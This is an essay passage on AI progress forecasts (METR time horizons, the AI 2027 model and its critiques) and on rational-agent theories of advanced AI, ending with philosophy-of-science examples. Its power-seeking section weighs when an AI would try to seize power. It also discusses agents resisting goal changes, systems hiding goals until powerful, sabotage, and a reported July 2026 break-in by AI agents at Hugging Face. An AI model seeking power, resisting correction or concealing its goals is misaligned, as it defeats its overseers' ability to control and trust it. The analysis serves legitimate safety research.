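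METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision of the tasks, found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but newer systems were already improving about twice as fast. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the revision, put their doubling time at about 3.5 months and predicted a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer cheaply expand the new kind of training. The November figure does not show this slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also dates the faster pace to the first reasoning systems, but its evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

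None of this rules out a later plateau. An S-curve starts out almost exactly exponential, and the fraction by which it falls below the exponential equals the fraction of its ceiling it has reached. If the ceiling were 270 hours, a system at 27 hours would be 10% below the exponential trend. METR could not detect a gap that small with intervals as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The data can rule out a ceiling that progress has already passed, but they provide little evidence about one ten times higher.

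### The AI 2027 timelines model

Some forecasters expected the trend to bend upward instead. In April 2025 a small group published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over programming early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. One of the models behind it estimates when developers will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any programming task the best engineers can, but faster and more cheaply. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder.

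The group gave 45% weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

The table compares this with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. It leaves out a further speed-up the model adds for AI systems helping with research.

| Doublings | 80% horizon | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
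|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 20 | about 130 working years | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| Infinitely many | infinite | never | 45 months |

Shrinking doubling times also make the forecast less sensitive to the horizon a superhuman coder is assumed to need. One of the two main forecasters thought it needed a horizon of a month and a half, and the other thought ten years. The longer horizon is reached about 28 months after the shorter one if the doubling time is constant, but less than 8 months after it if the doubling time shrinks.

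In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique arguing mainly that the data could not support this choice of curve. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. By disregarding some points or assuming a later plateau, titotal could also draw curves on which superhuman coders arrived within about a year, in ten years or never.

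In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters rejected most of the criticisms and defended giving the faster curve substantial weight. They agreed that many curves fit the data, but said they had chosen theirs mainly for two conceptual reasons. First, an AI system better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if developers can build one with finite computing power, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. Second, long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one to another, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than doubling it from 1 to 2 minutes. They now thought they should have given the faster curve more than 45% of the weight.

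These arguments give some reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but hardly any to expect it to bend at 15 minutes. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated how much easier the doublings should get before checking what his estimates implied for the model. They put most of the effect at tasks lasting weeks or months and suggested that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons. The group had found no better curve that was equally simple, so it kept this one for its next model and raised the factor from 0.9 to 0.92.

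The date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the factor. The original version fixed the factor at 0.9, with no allowance for uncertainty, which puts the date 45 months after the start. A factor of 0.92 moves it to 56 months, and 0.95 to 90. The starting horizon has no effect, so an AI system that could only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same date. The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because their argument links the speed of doubling to ability. That makes the model consistent, but the date still depends on two numbers that cannot be estimated precisely from a short and noisy record.

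Data since then have not settled the matter either. On the curve with a shrinking doubling time, horizons double 5.6 times in the 20 months after April 2025, or once every 3.6 months on average. METR's November figure is also 3.6 months, which would fit a constant doubling time equally well. But over the following 12 months, horizons would grow about 10-fold with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months and more than 70-fold with a shrinking one, so even poor measurements should be enough to distinguish the two by the end of 2027.

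### Running the model backward

titotal checked the model without new data by running it backward from 2025 to see what it implied about earlier years. The model put AI research in 2022 well below its normal speed, as if the AI tools of the time had slowed researchers down.

The cause was a bug in how the code increased the model's multiplier for how much AI systems speed up research, which rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when superhuman coders arrive. The code raised the whole multiplier in equal proportions, so halfway through it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to do this only with the part above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. That gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point, and the multiplier never drops below 1 in the past. With the bug fixed, the backward run looked much better, and the faster-than-exponential curve also fitted METR's old data better. The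 forecasters admit that this second improvement was luck, since they had not run the model backward before publishing it.

Fixing the bug delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about 9 months. Together with other corrections, some of them from another critic, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group paid titotal $500. It also defended publishing the model, arguing that people choosing a career already make assumptions about AI, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal would rather people made plans that work under many different futures. Both positions have some merit, but a median that moves by more than two years after corrections should not carry much weight in anyone's plans.

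The assumption that AI systems would speed up AI research has held up better. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on a broad index of abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The scenario also had a multiplier of 1.9 for the end of 2026, but the match is partly a coincidence because the scenario's multiplier applied to software research, not benchmark scores.

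### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 contained many predictions with dates, and its authors have graded them twice. They express each result as a pace relative to the scenario, so if an AI system reaches a level after 12 months that the scenario predicted after 9, the pace is 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) reported an overall pace of about 65%. Other ways of scoring the same year gave different results.

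| Method | Pace |
|---|---|
| Average over categories of prediction | 58–66% |
| Mean of the individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of the individual predictions | 84% |
| Coding time horizon, against the published graph | 66% |
| Coding time horizon, against the model's own trajectory | 104% |

The last two rows use the same measurements of AI systems. The group had illustrated the scenario with a graph of rising time horizons, but titotal noticed that the curve did not come from the model. Lifland then plotted simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does, and they rose more slowly at first than the published curve. The published curve took 6.6 months to reach a time horizon that the model's trajectory reached after 10.4 months. If AI systems reached that horizon ten months into the forecast, a reader comparing them with the graph would think progress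 was slow, although it would be slightly ahead of the model's forecast.

Averaging over predictions gives a different score from averaging over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and most of those were on pace. If all seven computing predictions scored 100% and the other eight, in four categories, all scored 50%, the average over predictions would be 73%, but the average over the five categories would be 60%. The AI Futures Project prefers to average over categories because the main uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of computing power produces. This reason is sensible, and it resembles how climate scientists separate errors in emissions from errors in the physics.

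The scenario's accuracy varied between measures within the same category. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted.

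In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%. AI had advanced quickly in the meantime, but the set of predictions had also changed. The group dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and those for computing power in late 2025, where the predictions had mostly done well. It also left out a prediction about China's largest AI company because it had too little data. Dropping old predictions is reasonable because they are weaker evidence of the present pace, but it means the new figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%. The new grade also included public concern about AI, which was the worst miss. The forecasters later agreed that this might not belong in a measure of technical progress, and removing it would raise the score again.

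Revising a baseline also makes it harder to compare progress with a forecast. The group lowered its estimate of how much AI systems were already speeding up research in early 2025. Suppose a forecast has this speedup multiplier rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, and the forecasters later decide it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The pace of progress is 67% of the forecast if measured by the size of the increase (0.2 instead of 0.3), but zero if measured by level, because the multiplier ended the year at the forecast's starting value. Fisheries scientists have a similar difficulty when a new assessment changes the estimated size of past stocks.

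The forecasters also use the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. At a pace of 65%, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slows as they expect. This adjustment lengthens the timetable but keeps the acceleration at the end. The grades so far cover the early part of the scenario, where a faster-than-exponential curve and an ordinary exponential differ least, so a good grade supports both.

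## The rational agent as a model of advanced AI

AI 2027 tried to predict when AI systems would become superintelligent. Many theorists who try to predict how such systems would behave start from the model of a rational agent. In this model, an advanced AI system acts as if it had a fixed goal, knew how likely each available action was to achieve it, and always chose the best one. Superintelligent systems do not exist yet, so nobody can compare the predictions with outcomes. Researchers therefore argue about how much they can learn from mathematics and from present AI systems.

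### Expected utility and the argument from losses

The model's mathematical basis is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, restates it for mathematicians new to the field. An agent chooses between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
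- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: tiny changes in the probabilities never abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers.

By the theorem, such an agent behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the lottery with the highest average utility. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a 70% chance of A with a 30% chance of C. If A has utility 1 and C has 0, then B has 0.7. These numbers determine all its other choices among lotteries over the three outcomes. For example, it will choose a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C, with an average utility of 0.4, over an even chance of B or C, with an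 average of 0.35.

None of this shows that a real agent meets the conditions. The usual argument that advanced AI systems will meet them is that agents that don't will lose out. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A might own B and pay a dollar to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It would then own B again and have three dollars less. Levine suggests that competition may therefore favor agents that look like maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way. Developers also train AI agents to earn high rewards, though a trained system need not adopt the reward as its goal.

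The argument has gaps. The agent loses money only if somebody offers those trades in that order, and an agent that foresees the whole sequence can refuse the first one. Completeness is especially hard to defend this way. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent that cannot rank some options can still avoid sure losses if it remembers which options it has turned down and never later picks something it likes less than one of them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents maximize expected utility but doubts that optimization must produce such agents.

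The model can also fit any behavior if an "outcome" includes everything the agent does along the way. Any behavior then maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the exact actions the agent took and 0 to everything else. The agent that paid three dollars to get B back would then count as rational, with a preference for that sequence of trades. The model makes predictions only when a theorist limits what utility can depend on.

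### A derivation of power-seeking

In Tarsney's model, an agent's utility depends only on the final outcome. The agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Since nobody knows what goals a future AI system will have, Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no set of utilities in advance. An instrumental goal is convergent if it is worth pursuing under most utility functions drawn this way.

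A small example shows why power might be such a goal. One door leads to outcome A, and another leads to a room where the agent can choose between B and C. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, so the second door is better for two-thirds of goals. If the second door led to a choice among 99 outcomes, it would be better for 99% of goals. Staying alive, having money and knowing things keep more outcomes available, so they are useful for many goals.

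Earlier theorems of this kind relied on narrower assumptions, such as an agent that maximizes a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Tarsney allows any ranking of final outcomes and several definitions of power, and concludes that the claim about power contains at least some truth. But no convergent goal is enough to rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent must choose between A for certain and an even chance of B or C. The gamble is better under about two-thirds of goals if goals typically make one outcome good and two bad, but A is better under about two-thirds if they typically make two outcomes good and one bad. Knowing only that the goals have no overall bias toward any outcome is therefore not enough to tell which choice is more likely.

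Tarsney expects the prediction to be more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome, so having that power would serve any goal at least as well as any other option. Suppose that an attempt to seize such power succeeds with probability p, that success has utility 1 and failure 0, and that leaving the world alone has a utility equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The attempt is then worthwhile for a fraction p of goals. A system with a 1% chance of success would usually leave the world alone, while one with a 95% chance would usually try to seize power.

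Even if an AI system tends to seek power, catastrophe follows only if developers fail to train the tendency out and the system is capable enough to do great harm. Tarsney takes no firm view on how hard that training will be. Theorists draw goals at random because they don't know which goals a system will have, but developers choose their training data and reward with some care, so a real system's goals may be very unlike most goals drawn at random.

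### Three idealizations

The model assumes unlimited computation, because choosing the best plan means comparing all of them. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps, and a computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years. Levine describes an alternative from neuroscience in which the agent restricts its beliefs to a simple family and uses the closest approximation. Assuming unlimited computation does some harm, but how much depends on the question. A chess program also takes shortcuts, and anyone can predict that it will beat a beginner, though not which moves it will make. Computational limits matter much more for predicting whether a future AI system would find a workable plan for seizing power.

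The rational agent model also treats preferences as fixed, whereas people revise their goals and language models take on new ones with every request. Theorists do have an argument for why goals might be stable. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible should expect fewer of them if somebody changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. But this argument only applies to a system that already has a lasting goal about the world, and doesn't explain how a system would come to have one.

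Finally, the agent in Tarsney's trees knows every branch, probability and possible outcome, whereas a real agent has to think of its options first. This also matters for the theorist, because many fears about advanced AI concern plans that its designers never thought of, and any list of options a theorist writes down will leave those plans out.

### Bias and variance in the errors of AI systems

A rational agent with the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way every time, while a system without a stable goal should go wrong in different ways. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess" theory, according to which behavior becomes less coherent as intelligence increases. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project that included Sohl-Dickstein, tested this on AI systems by asking each question at least 30 times. They split the error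 into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

and defined error-incoherence as the variance, summed over all questions, divided by the total error. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Here are three imaginary systems answering a question whose correct answer is 10.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
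|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the system would respond to being disconnected. The systems were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and much weaker than today's best. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a probability-based version of the split, and for the software repairs, they recorded which tests the repaired program passed.

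On every task, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which the systems reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The half of the runs with longer reasoning was clearly more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. But when they raised the amount of reasoning allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly for every system except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may be more a sign that a system is unsure than a cause of inconsistent answers.

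The results for size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence was lower in larger systems on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey, one group rated the intelligence of animals, humans, organizations and AI systems, and another group rated their coherence. Those rated more intelligent were rated less coherent.

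Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. If squared bias and variance are equal, averaging ten independent answers cuts error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) from 50% to about 9%. Experiments with o4-mini confirmed the effect, but averaging helps little when an agent's actions are irreversible.

### The dispute over the word "incoherent"

Critics objected that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the usual sense. A system with a squared bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand is almost always right, yet its error-incoherence is 99.9%, while a broken system that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores zero. A good poker player would also look incoherent, because playing well involves bluffing unpredictably.

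If a system answers a multiple-choice question correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its error-incoherence is exactly p under the squared-error version of the measure. An AI system that sabotaged a task in one run out of ten, always in the same way, would therefore score 0.9. The measure compares separate runs, so it cannot show whether the system pursued a goal consistently within the run that went wrong, and one such run may be enough to do serious damage.

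More mistakes do not necessarily mean more error-incoherence. In the example just given, a harder question lowers p and so lowers error-incoherence. Other critics overlooked this when they called the result for longer reasoning trivial on the grounds that harder tasks produce more mistakes. A better objection is that the comparison within questions may reflect the questions rather than the system. Some questions may have only one answer that can be made plausible in a short argument, but several that can be made plausible in a long one. Longer runs would then scatter more whichever system produced them.

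Sohl-Dickstein replied that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do not try to change its split between bias and variance. He was concerned with what the remaining failures of a very capable system will look like, and he considered failures that differ from run to run less worrying than ones that all push toward the same unwanted goal. He also thought that measured trends were a better guide to future systems than thought experiments, though he accepted that the relationship with model size was complex. After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised a shorter summary of the work, in which they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent and describe the finding about longer reasoning as their most robust.

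The reply is fair about what the study set out to measure, but the study's tasks limit what it can show. Each task had a clear correct answer, and the researchers believed that training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They warn that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting part of the bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink. Reward models have errors of this kind. The study therefore provides little evidence about systems that become very good at pursuing a badly chosen objective, and the researchers say this makes research on such objectives relatively more important.

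### Evidence of goals and beliefs

Some AI systems have consistently pursued the wrong goal. Levine describes an experiment in which a system learned to play a video game whose coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system still ran competently to the right. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI systems. According to Levine, another AI agent had given them the goal. Such an attack takes sustained effort toward an end, which fits the rational-agent model, but adopting another agent's goal fits the model's assumption of fixed preferences much less well.

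As time horizons grow, small error rates add up over more steps, so a system that completes a day's work on software must be very reliable or good at detecting its own errors. Either ability could serve a bad goal as well as a good one.

The model also implies that an agent's choices should follow from its beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They asked an AI system for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide. They assumed no particular utility function and allowed for some randomness in the choices.

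In their first test, the system's action should give no information about the patient beyond the stated probability. Suppose a system states a 30% probability of a condition for each of 100 patients and diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 have the condition, but only 10 of the others do, the stated probabilities are right on average. But the rate is 40% among the patients it diagnosed and 20% among the rest, so the system had information that its stated probabilities left out.

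All 16 combinations of system and task failed this test, though often not by much. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, though the interval for DeepSeek included zero. The second test requires a higher stated probability to shift choices toward actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Nine combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed, and the other six were consistent with a weaker version of this requirement.

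The stated probabilities were also inconsistent with one another. A patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks with and without some further symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The systems usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical baseline did. Yamin and colleagues describe the strongest systems as close to agents that act on their stated beliefs, which modestly supports the rational-agent model for those systems on those tasks. They tested only three systems, one of them at two levels of reasoning, which is too few to show that the fit improves with ability. The tests would also miss a capable system that deliberately misreported its beliefs.

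### What present systems can show about future ones

Defenders of the rational-agent model can accept all these results and reply that the model was meant for other systems, those that can plan, carry out and adapt long projects in the real world. They think an AI must pursue goals coherently to do this, however developers build it. Developers may later replace or further train a system that now gives a different answer each time. A system that concealed its goals until it was powerful would also look harmless in any earlier test of its behavior.

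This reply has some merit. Present systems differ from the imagined ones in the respects that matter most to the argument, and an agronomist who has data only from lightly fertilized fields knows little about heavily fertilized ones. But if no result from present systems could count against the theory, such results can't support it either.

Suppose a certain test on present systems has a 60% chance of finding consistent pursuit of a wrong goal if the theory is true, and a 30% chance if its rival is true. A positive result then doubles the odds on the theory, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If the chance were the same under both, neither result would change the odds. Anyone who cites the coin game as support for the theory should therefore be willing to count some other result against it.

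A more testable version of the theory would predict how AI systems change as they develop. As they take on longer projects, they should accept fewer series of trades that leave them worse off, keep the same aims when a request is reworded, and more often gather resources nobody asked for. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps earned credit for stating in advance how the Phillips curve would fail, and defenders of the rational-agent model could earn similar credit by stating how strong these trends should be by a given date.

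Without such predictions, the theory is poorly supported, but that is not evidence that advanced AI will be safe. A danger with a 5% chance of being real can justify a costly precaution if the harm would be large enough.

### Models too simple to contain the danger

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson argue in *Extinction Risks from AI* that mathematics may not offer a way around the lack of evidence. They consider the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that almost any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and the hypothesis leaves open how much optimization would be needed.

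A mathematical model has to be interpreted before any of its states can stand for extinction. Kovarik does this with an interpretation map, which assigns a state of the real world to each state of the model. The states of a chess program can stand for positions in a real game, in which case none of them represents human extinction. They could instead stand for stages of a war between kingdoms, and some could then represent people dying, but chess is a poor model of such a war. The map also has to be reasonable, because a theorist could otherwise make the hypothesis true of any model by mapping every state to extinction.

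Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a model must contain to be informative about a particular argument. Someone who thinks a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves cannot test this claim with a model in which the Moon stands still. They apply the same reasoning to each step of an argument for extinction.

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
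| People cannot specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as "harm" are not basic parts of the model | An agent with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| An agent with the wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings | Nearly everything can be changed or taken apart | A virtual conference center with fixed furniture |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Some states stand for extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant, uninhabited part of the universe |
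| A powerful agent gets around restrictions | At least one way to do so, such as making copies of itself or acting through other agents | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

They add that the theorist must have chosen the model mainly because it is reasonably accurate. For rigorous results, an outstanding team of experts must also be able to find nearly optimal strategies in the model and prove that they are nearly optimal. Some versions of poker meet this condition, but the real world does not. Each of the other conditions seems to make a model more complicated, so perhaps no model meets them all and still allows proofs. Kovarik conjectures that the hypothesis fails in any reasonably accurate model simple enough to analyze, even if it is true of the real world. If so, the lack of a proof that AI is dangerous would be only weak evidence that it is safe.

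The rocket principle is sound, and it rules out many simple models. The conjecture is less secure. It rests on an impression that each condition adds complexity, but simple rules can produce rich worlds. In the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a few fixed rules, patterns can copy themselves and destroy one another.

Some proofs also don't require knowing a nearly optimal strategy. John Nash proved around 1950 that the first player in the board game Hex can always win on a board of any size, yet nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. A theorist might similarly prove that all the best strategies for a certain goal share some dangerous feature without finding any of them. AI tools are also extending what experts can prove.

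Researchers can also study the steps separately, as Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge. Tarsney's decision trees are relevant to the second step even though they contain no people, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes is relevant to the first. This approach works only if the separate models are compatible. If one result requires an agent with unlimited computation and another requires an agent that cannot foresee human resistance, the two results cannot be combined into a single argument.

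The accuracy condition is awkward because it concerns how someone arrived at a model, not what the model contains. Two researchers could write down the same equations, one to describe the world and the other as a metaphor, and only the first researcher's model would meet the condition.

The argument also applies to proofs of safety. A theorem that some design is harmless is little evidence of safety if the model omits the ways the design might do harm. If experiments with powerful AI are too dangerous and models that allow proofs are too simple, both sides lose a source of evidence. The argument then weakens one reason for confidence in safety without making extinction more likely.

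### Theorems with imperfect assumptions

A theorem about ideal agents can be useful even if its assumptions are false, because it shows which assumptions its conclusion depends on. This makes it much easier to correct than an informal argument. The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad criticized existing arguments that AI agents would seek power, and Tarsney responded by using more general assumptions and proving where the prediction stops holding.

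Some theorems also cover agents that are only nearly ideal. Levine describes one by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about inferring an agent's picture of the world from its choices. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments. The first cures 80% of patients with a certain gene and 20% of the rest, and the second cures the same share of both groups. An experimenter gradually raises the share of patients with the gene and records the share at which the agent switches to the first treatment. If the agent has the first treatment's cure rates right, it behaves as if the second cured 50% of patients when it switches at one-half, or 60% when it switches at two-thirds.

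Richens and Everitt repeat this method across many interventions. If the agent always makes the best choice, its behavior exactly reveals the causes that matter to its goal. If its results fall short of the best possible by at most δ, the errors in the recovered causal model grow only in proportion to δ when δ is small. This proves that a small departure from perfect rationality does little harm to the conclusion. Physicists who ignore friction likewise assume that a small simplification causes only a small error, usually without a proof.

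The theorem's other idealizations may matter more. The agent's decision must not change the parts of the environment that its goal depends on, which excludes long chains of consequences. The experimenter also has to know the agent's goal, because without that or some further assumption, the same behavior fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. For example, an agent that switches treatments late may think highly of the second treatment or may dislike giving the first.

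## What agreement with observed outcomes can and cannot show

Someone who models an AI system as a rational agent can say that it behaves as if it calculated expected utilities, whether or not it does, and that only its behavior matters. Milton Friedman defended economic theory this way in a 1953 essay that economists and philosophers have argued about ever since. *The Philosophy of Economics* (Hausman, 2007) reprints the essay with two of the replies.

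### Billiard players and used cars

Friedman's example is an expert billiard player. Anyone can predict the player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the equations of motion, judges every angle exactly by eye and solves the equations instantly. Friedman thought it didn't matter that these assumptions are false, because nobody becomes an expert without some way of reaching nearly the same result. Economists can likewise treat firms as if they knew their costs and demand exactly and maximized profits, since firms that do much worse tend to lose money and close. In Friedman's view, such a theory should be judged by whether it predicts what it is meant to explain, such as market prices, so surveys in which managers describe their decisions differently don't count against it.

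Herbert Simon, who studied how people in organizations make decisions, replied in 1963 that nobody had checked the prediction that firms charge the most profitable price either. An outsider can't work out that price any better than the firm can, so there is nothing to compare the actual price with. But there was plenty of evidence that managers do not make the calculations the theory describes. Simon wanted economists to observe how firms decide and build their theories on that. He accepted false assumptions only where real conditions are close enough to them for the predictions to be roughly right.

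In his 1992 reply, Hausman grants for the sake of argument that only the predictions matter. A good used car drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, but a sensible buyer still looks under the hood, because the test drive covers a few miles and the buyer cares about the next several years. A mechanic's opinion is especially useful if the owner plans to use the car in new circumstances, or if it breaks down. Hausman concedes that some faults are harmless, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska, and that inspection matters less for a car with a long record of running well.

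Suppose somebody tilts the billiard table by one degree and tells the player. A player who solved the equations would adjust at once, while one who learned by practice on level tables would probably miss for a while. Both descriptions of the player give the same predictions on a level table, so no number of games there would show which description to trust on a tilted one.

Friedman thought that a theory's success in one use gives some confidence in another, depending on how alike the two uses are, but does not justify every use. He wrote that a theory consists of a model and a set of rules for where to apply it, and that the rules are never complete. The formula for objects falling in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a moderate height but not for a feather. Someone drawing a graph can treat a chalk mark on a blackboard as a line with no thickness, but a chalk manufacturer who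 did the same would conclude that drawing it uses no chalk.

When conditions change, a follower of Friedman would look at how the theory had performed in similar conditions, and fall back on judgment if it had no such record. A follower of Hausman would ask which assumptions the change is likely to make false. In Britain in 1971, both would have been wary of the money-demand equations, whose whole record came from years when banks were under controls. But only Hausman's approach would have drawn attention to the equations' neglect of the interest that banks would soon be competing to pay on large deposits. It would not have shown officials how large the effect would be.

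### Which assumption failed

Breakdowns are harder to deal with than Hausman's car example suggests, because a failed prediction doesn't show which part is faulty. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists never test a theory on its own, because they also need auxiliary assumptions to get a prediction from it, for instance about their instruments or outside influences. If a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply an observation that doesn't occur, we can conclude only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951 and argued that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

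Nineteenth-century astronomers met this problem twice. By the 1840s Uranus was more than a minute of arc from its predicted position, too much to be an observing error. Some wondered whether Newton's law of gravity failed at great distances from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of every large planet, and calculated where an unknown one would have to be. In September 1846 the Berlin astronomer Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's position on his first night of searching.

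The prediction of Neptune's position succeeded partly by luck. Le Verrier and Adams had both guessed the planet's distance from a numerical pattern in the distances of the other planets, and put it at 36 or more times the Earth's distance from the Sun, when the true figure is 30. Their predicted direction was good in 1846 but would have been poor some decades earlier or later.

Mercury was the other case. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these, which leaves 43. Le Verrier, who noticed the excess in 1859, tried the same remedy again and proposed a planet, soon named Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades, particularly during eclipses, and a few reported seeing it, but it does not exist. This time the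 theory was wrong. Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, adds a shift of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

radians per orbit, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. Astronomers already knew every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

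Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, and it was reasonable both times. Suppose that an astronomer is 90% sure of the theory of gravity and, independently, 60% sure that no unknown mass is pulling on the planet. The observed motion is impossible if both are true, and equally likely in each of the other three cases. Seeing it should lower the astronomer's confidence in the theory only to 78%, while confidence that there is no unknown mass falls to 13%. But if the astronomer then makes a search that would find such a mass nine times out of ten, and finds nothing, confidence in the theory drops to 36%. Most of the damage to the theory comes from the search, which tests the auxiliary assumption separately. (In practice astronomers kept using Newton's theory until 1915, since they had nothing better.)

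Astronomers could have made a simpler change to the theory. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall noted that the unexplained excess in Mercury's perihelion advance would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. The revised law fits Mercury's orbit because Hall chose the exponent to make it fit. It also implies an extra shift of about 140 arcseconds a century in the Moon's orbit, which precise calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled out by 1903. The law would have passed Friedman's test if the test were applied only to Mercury's orbit, which the law was meant to explain.

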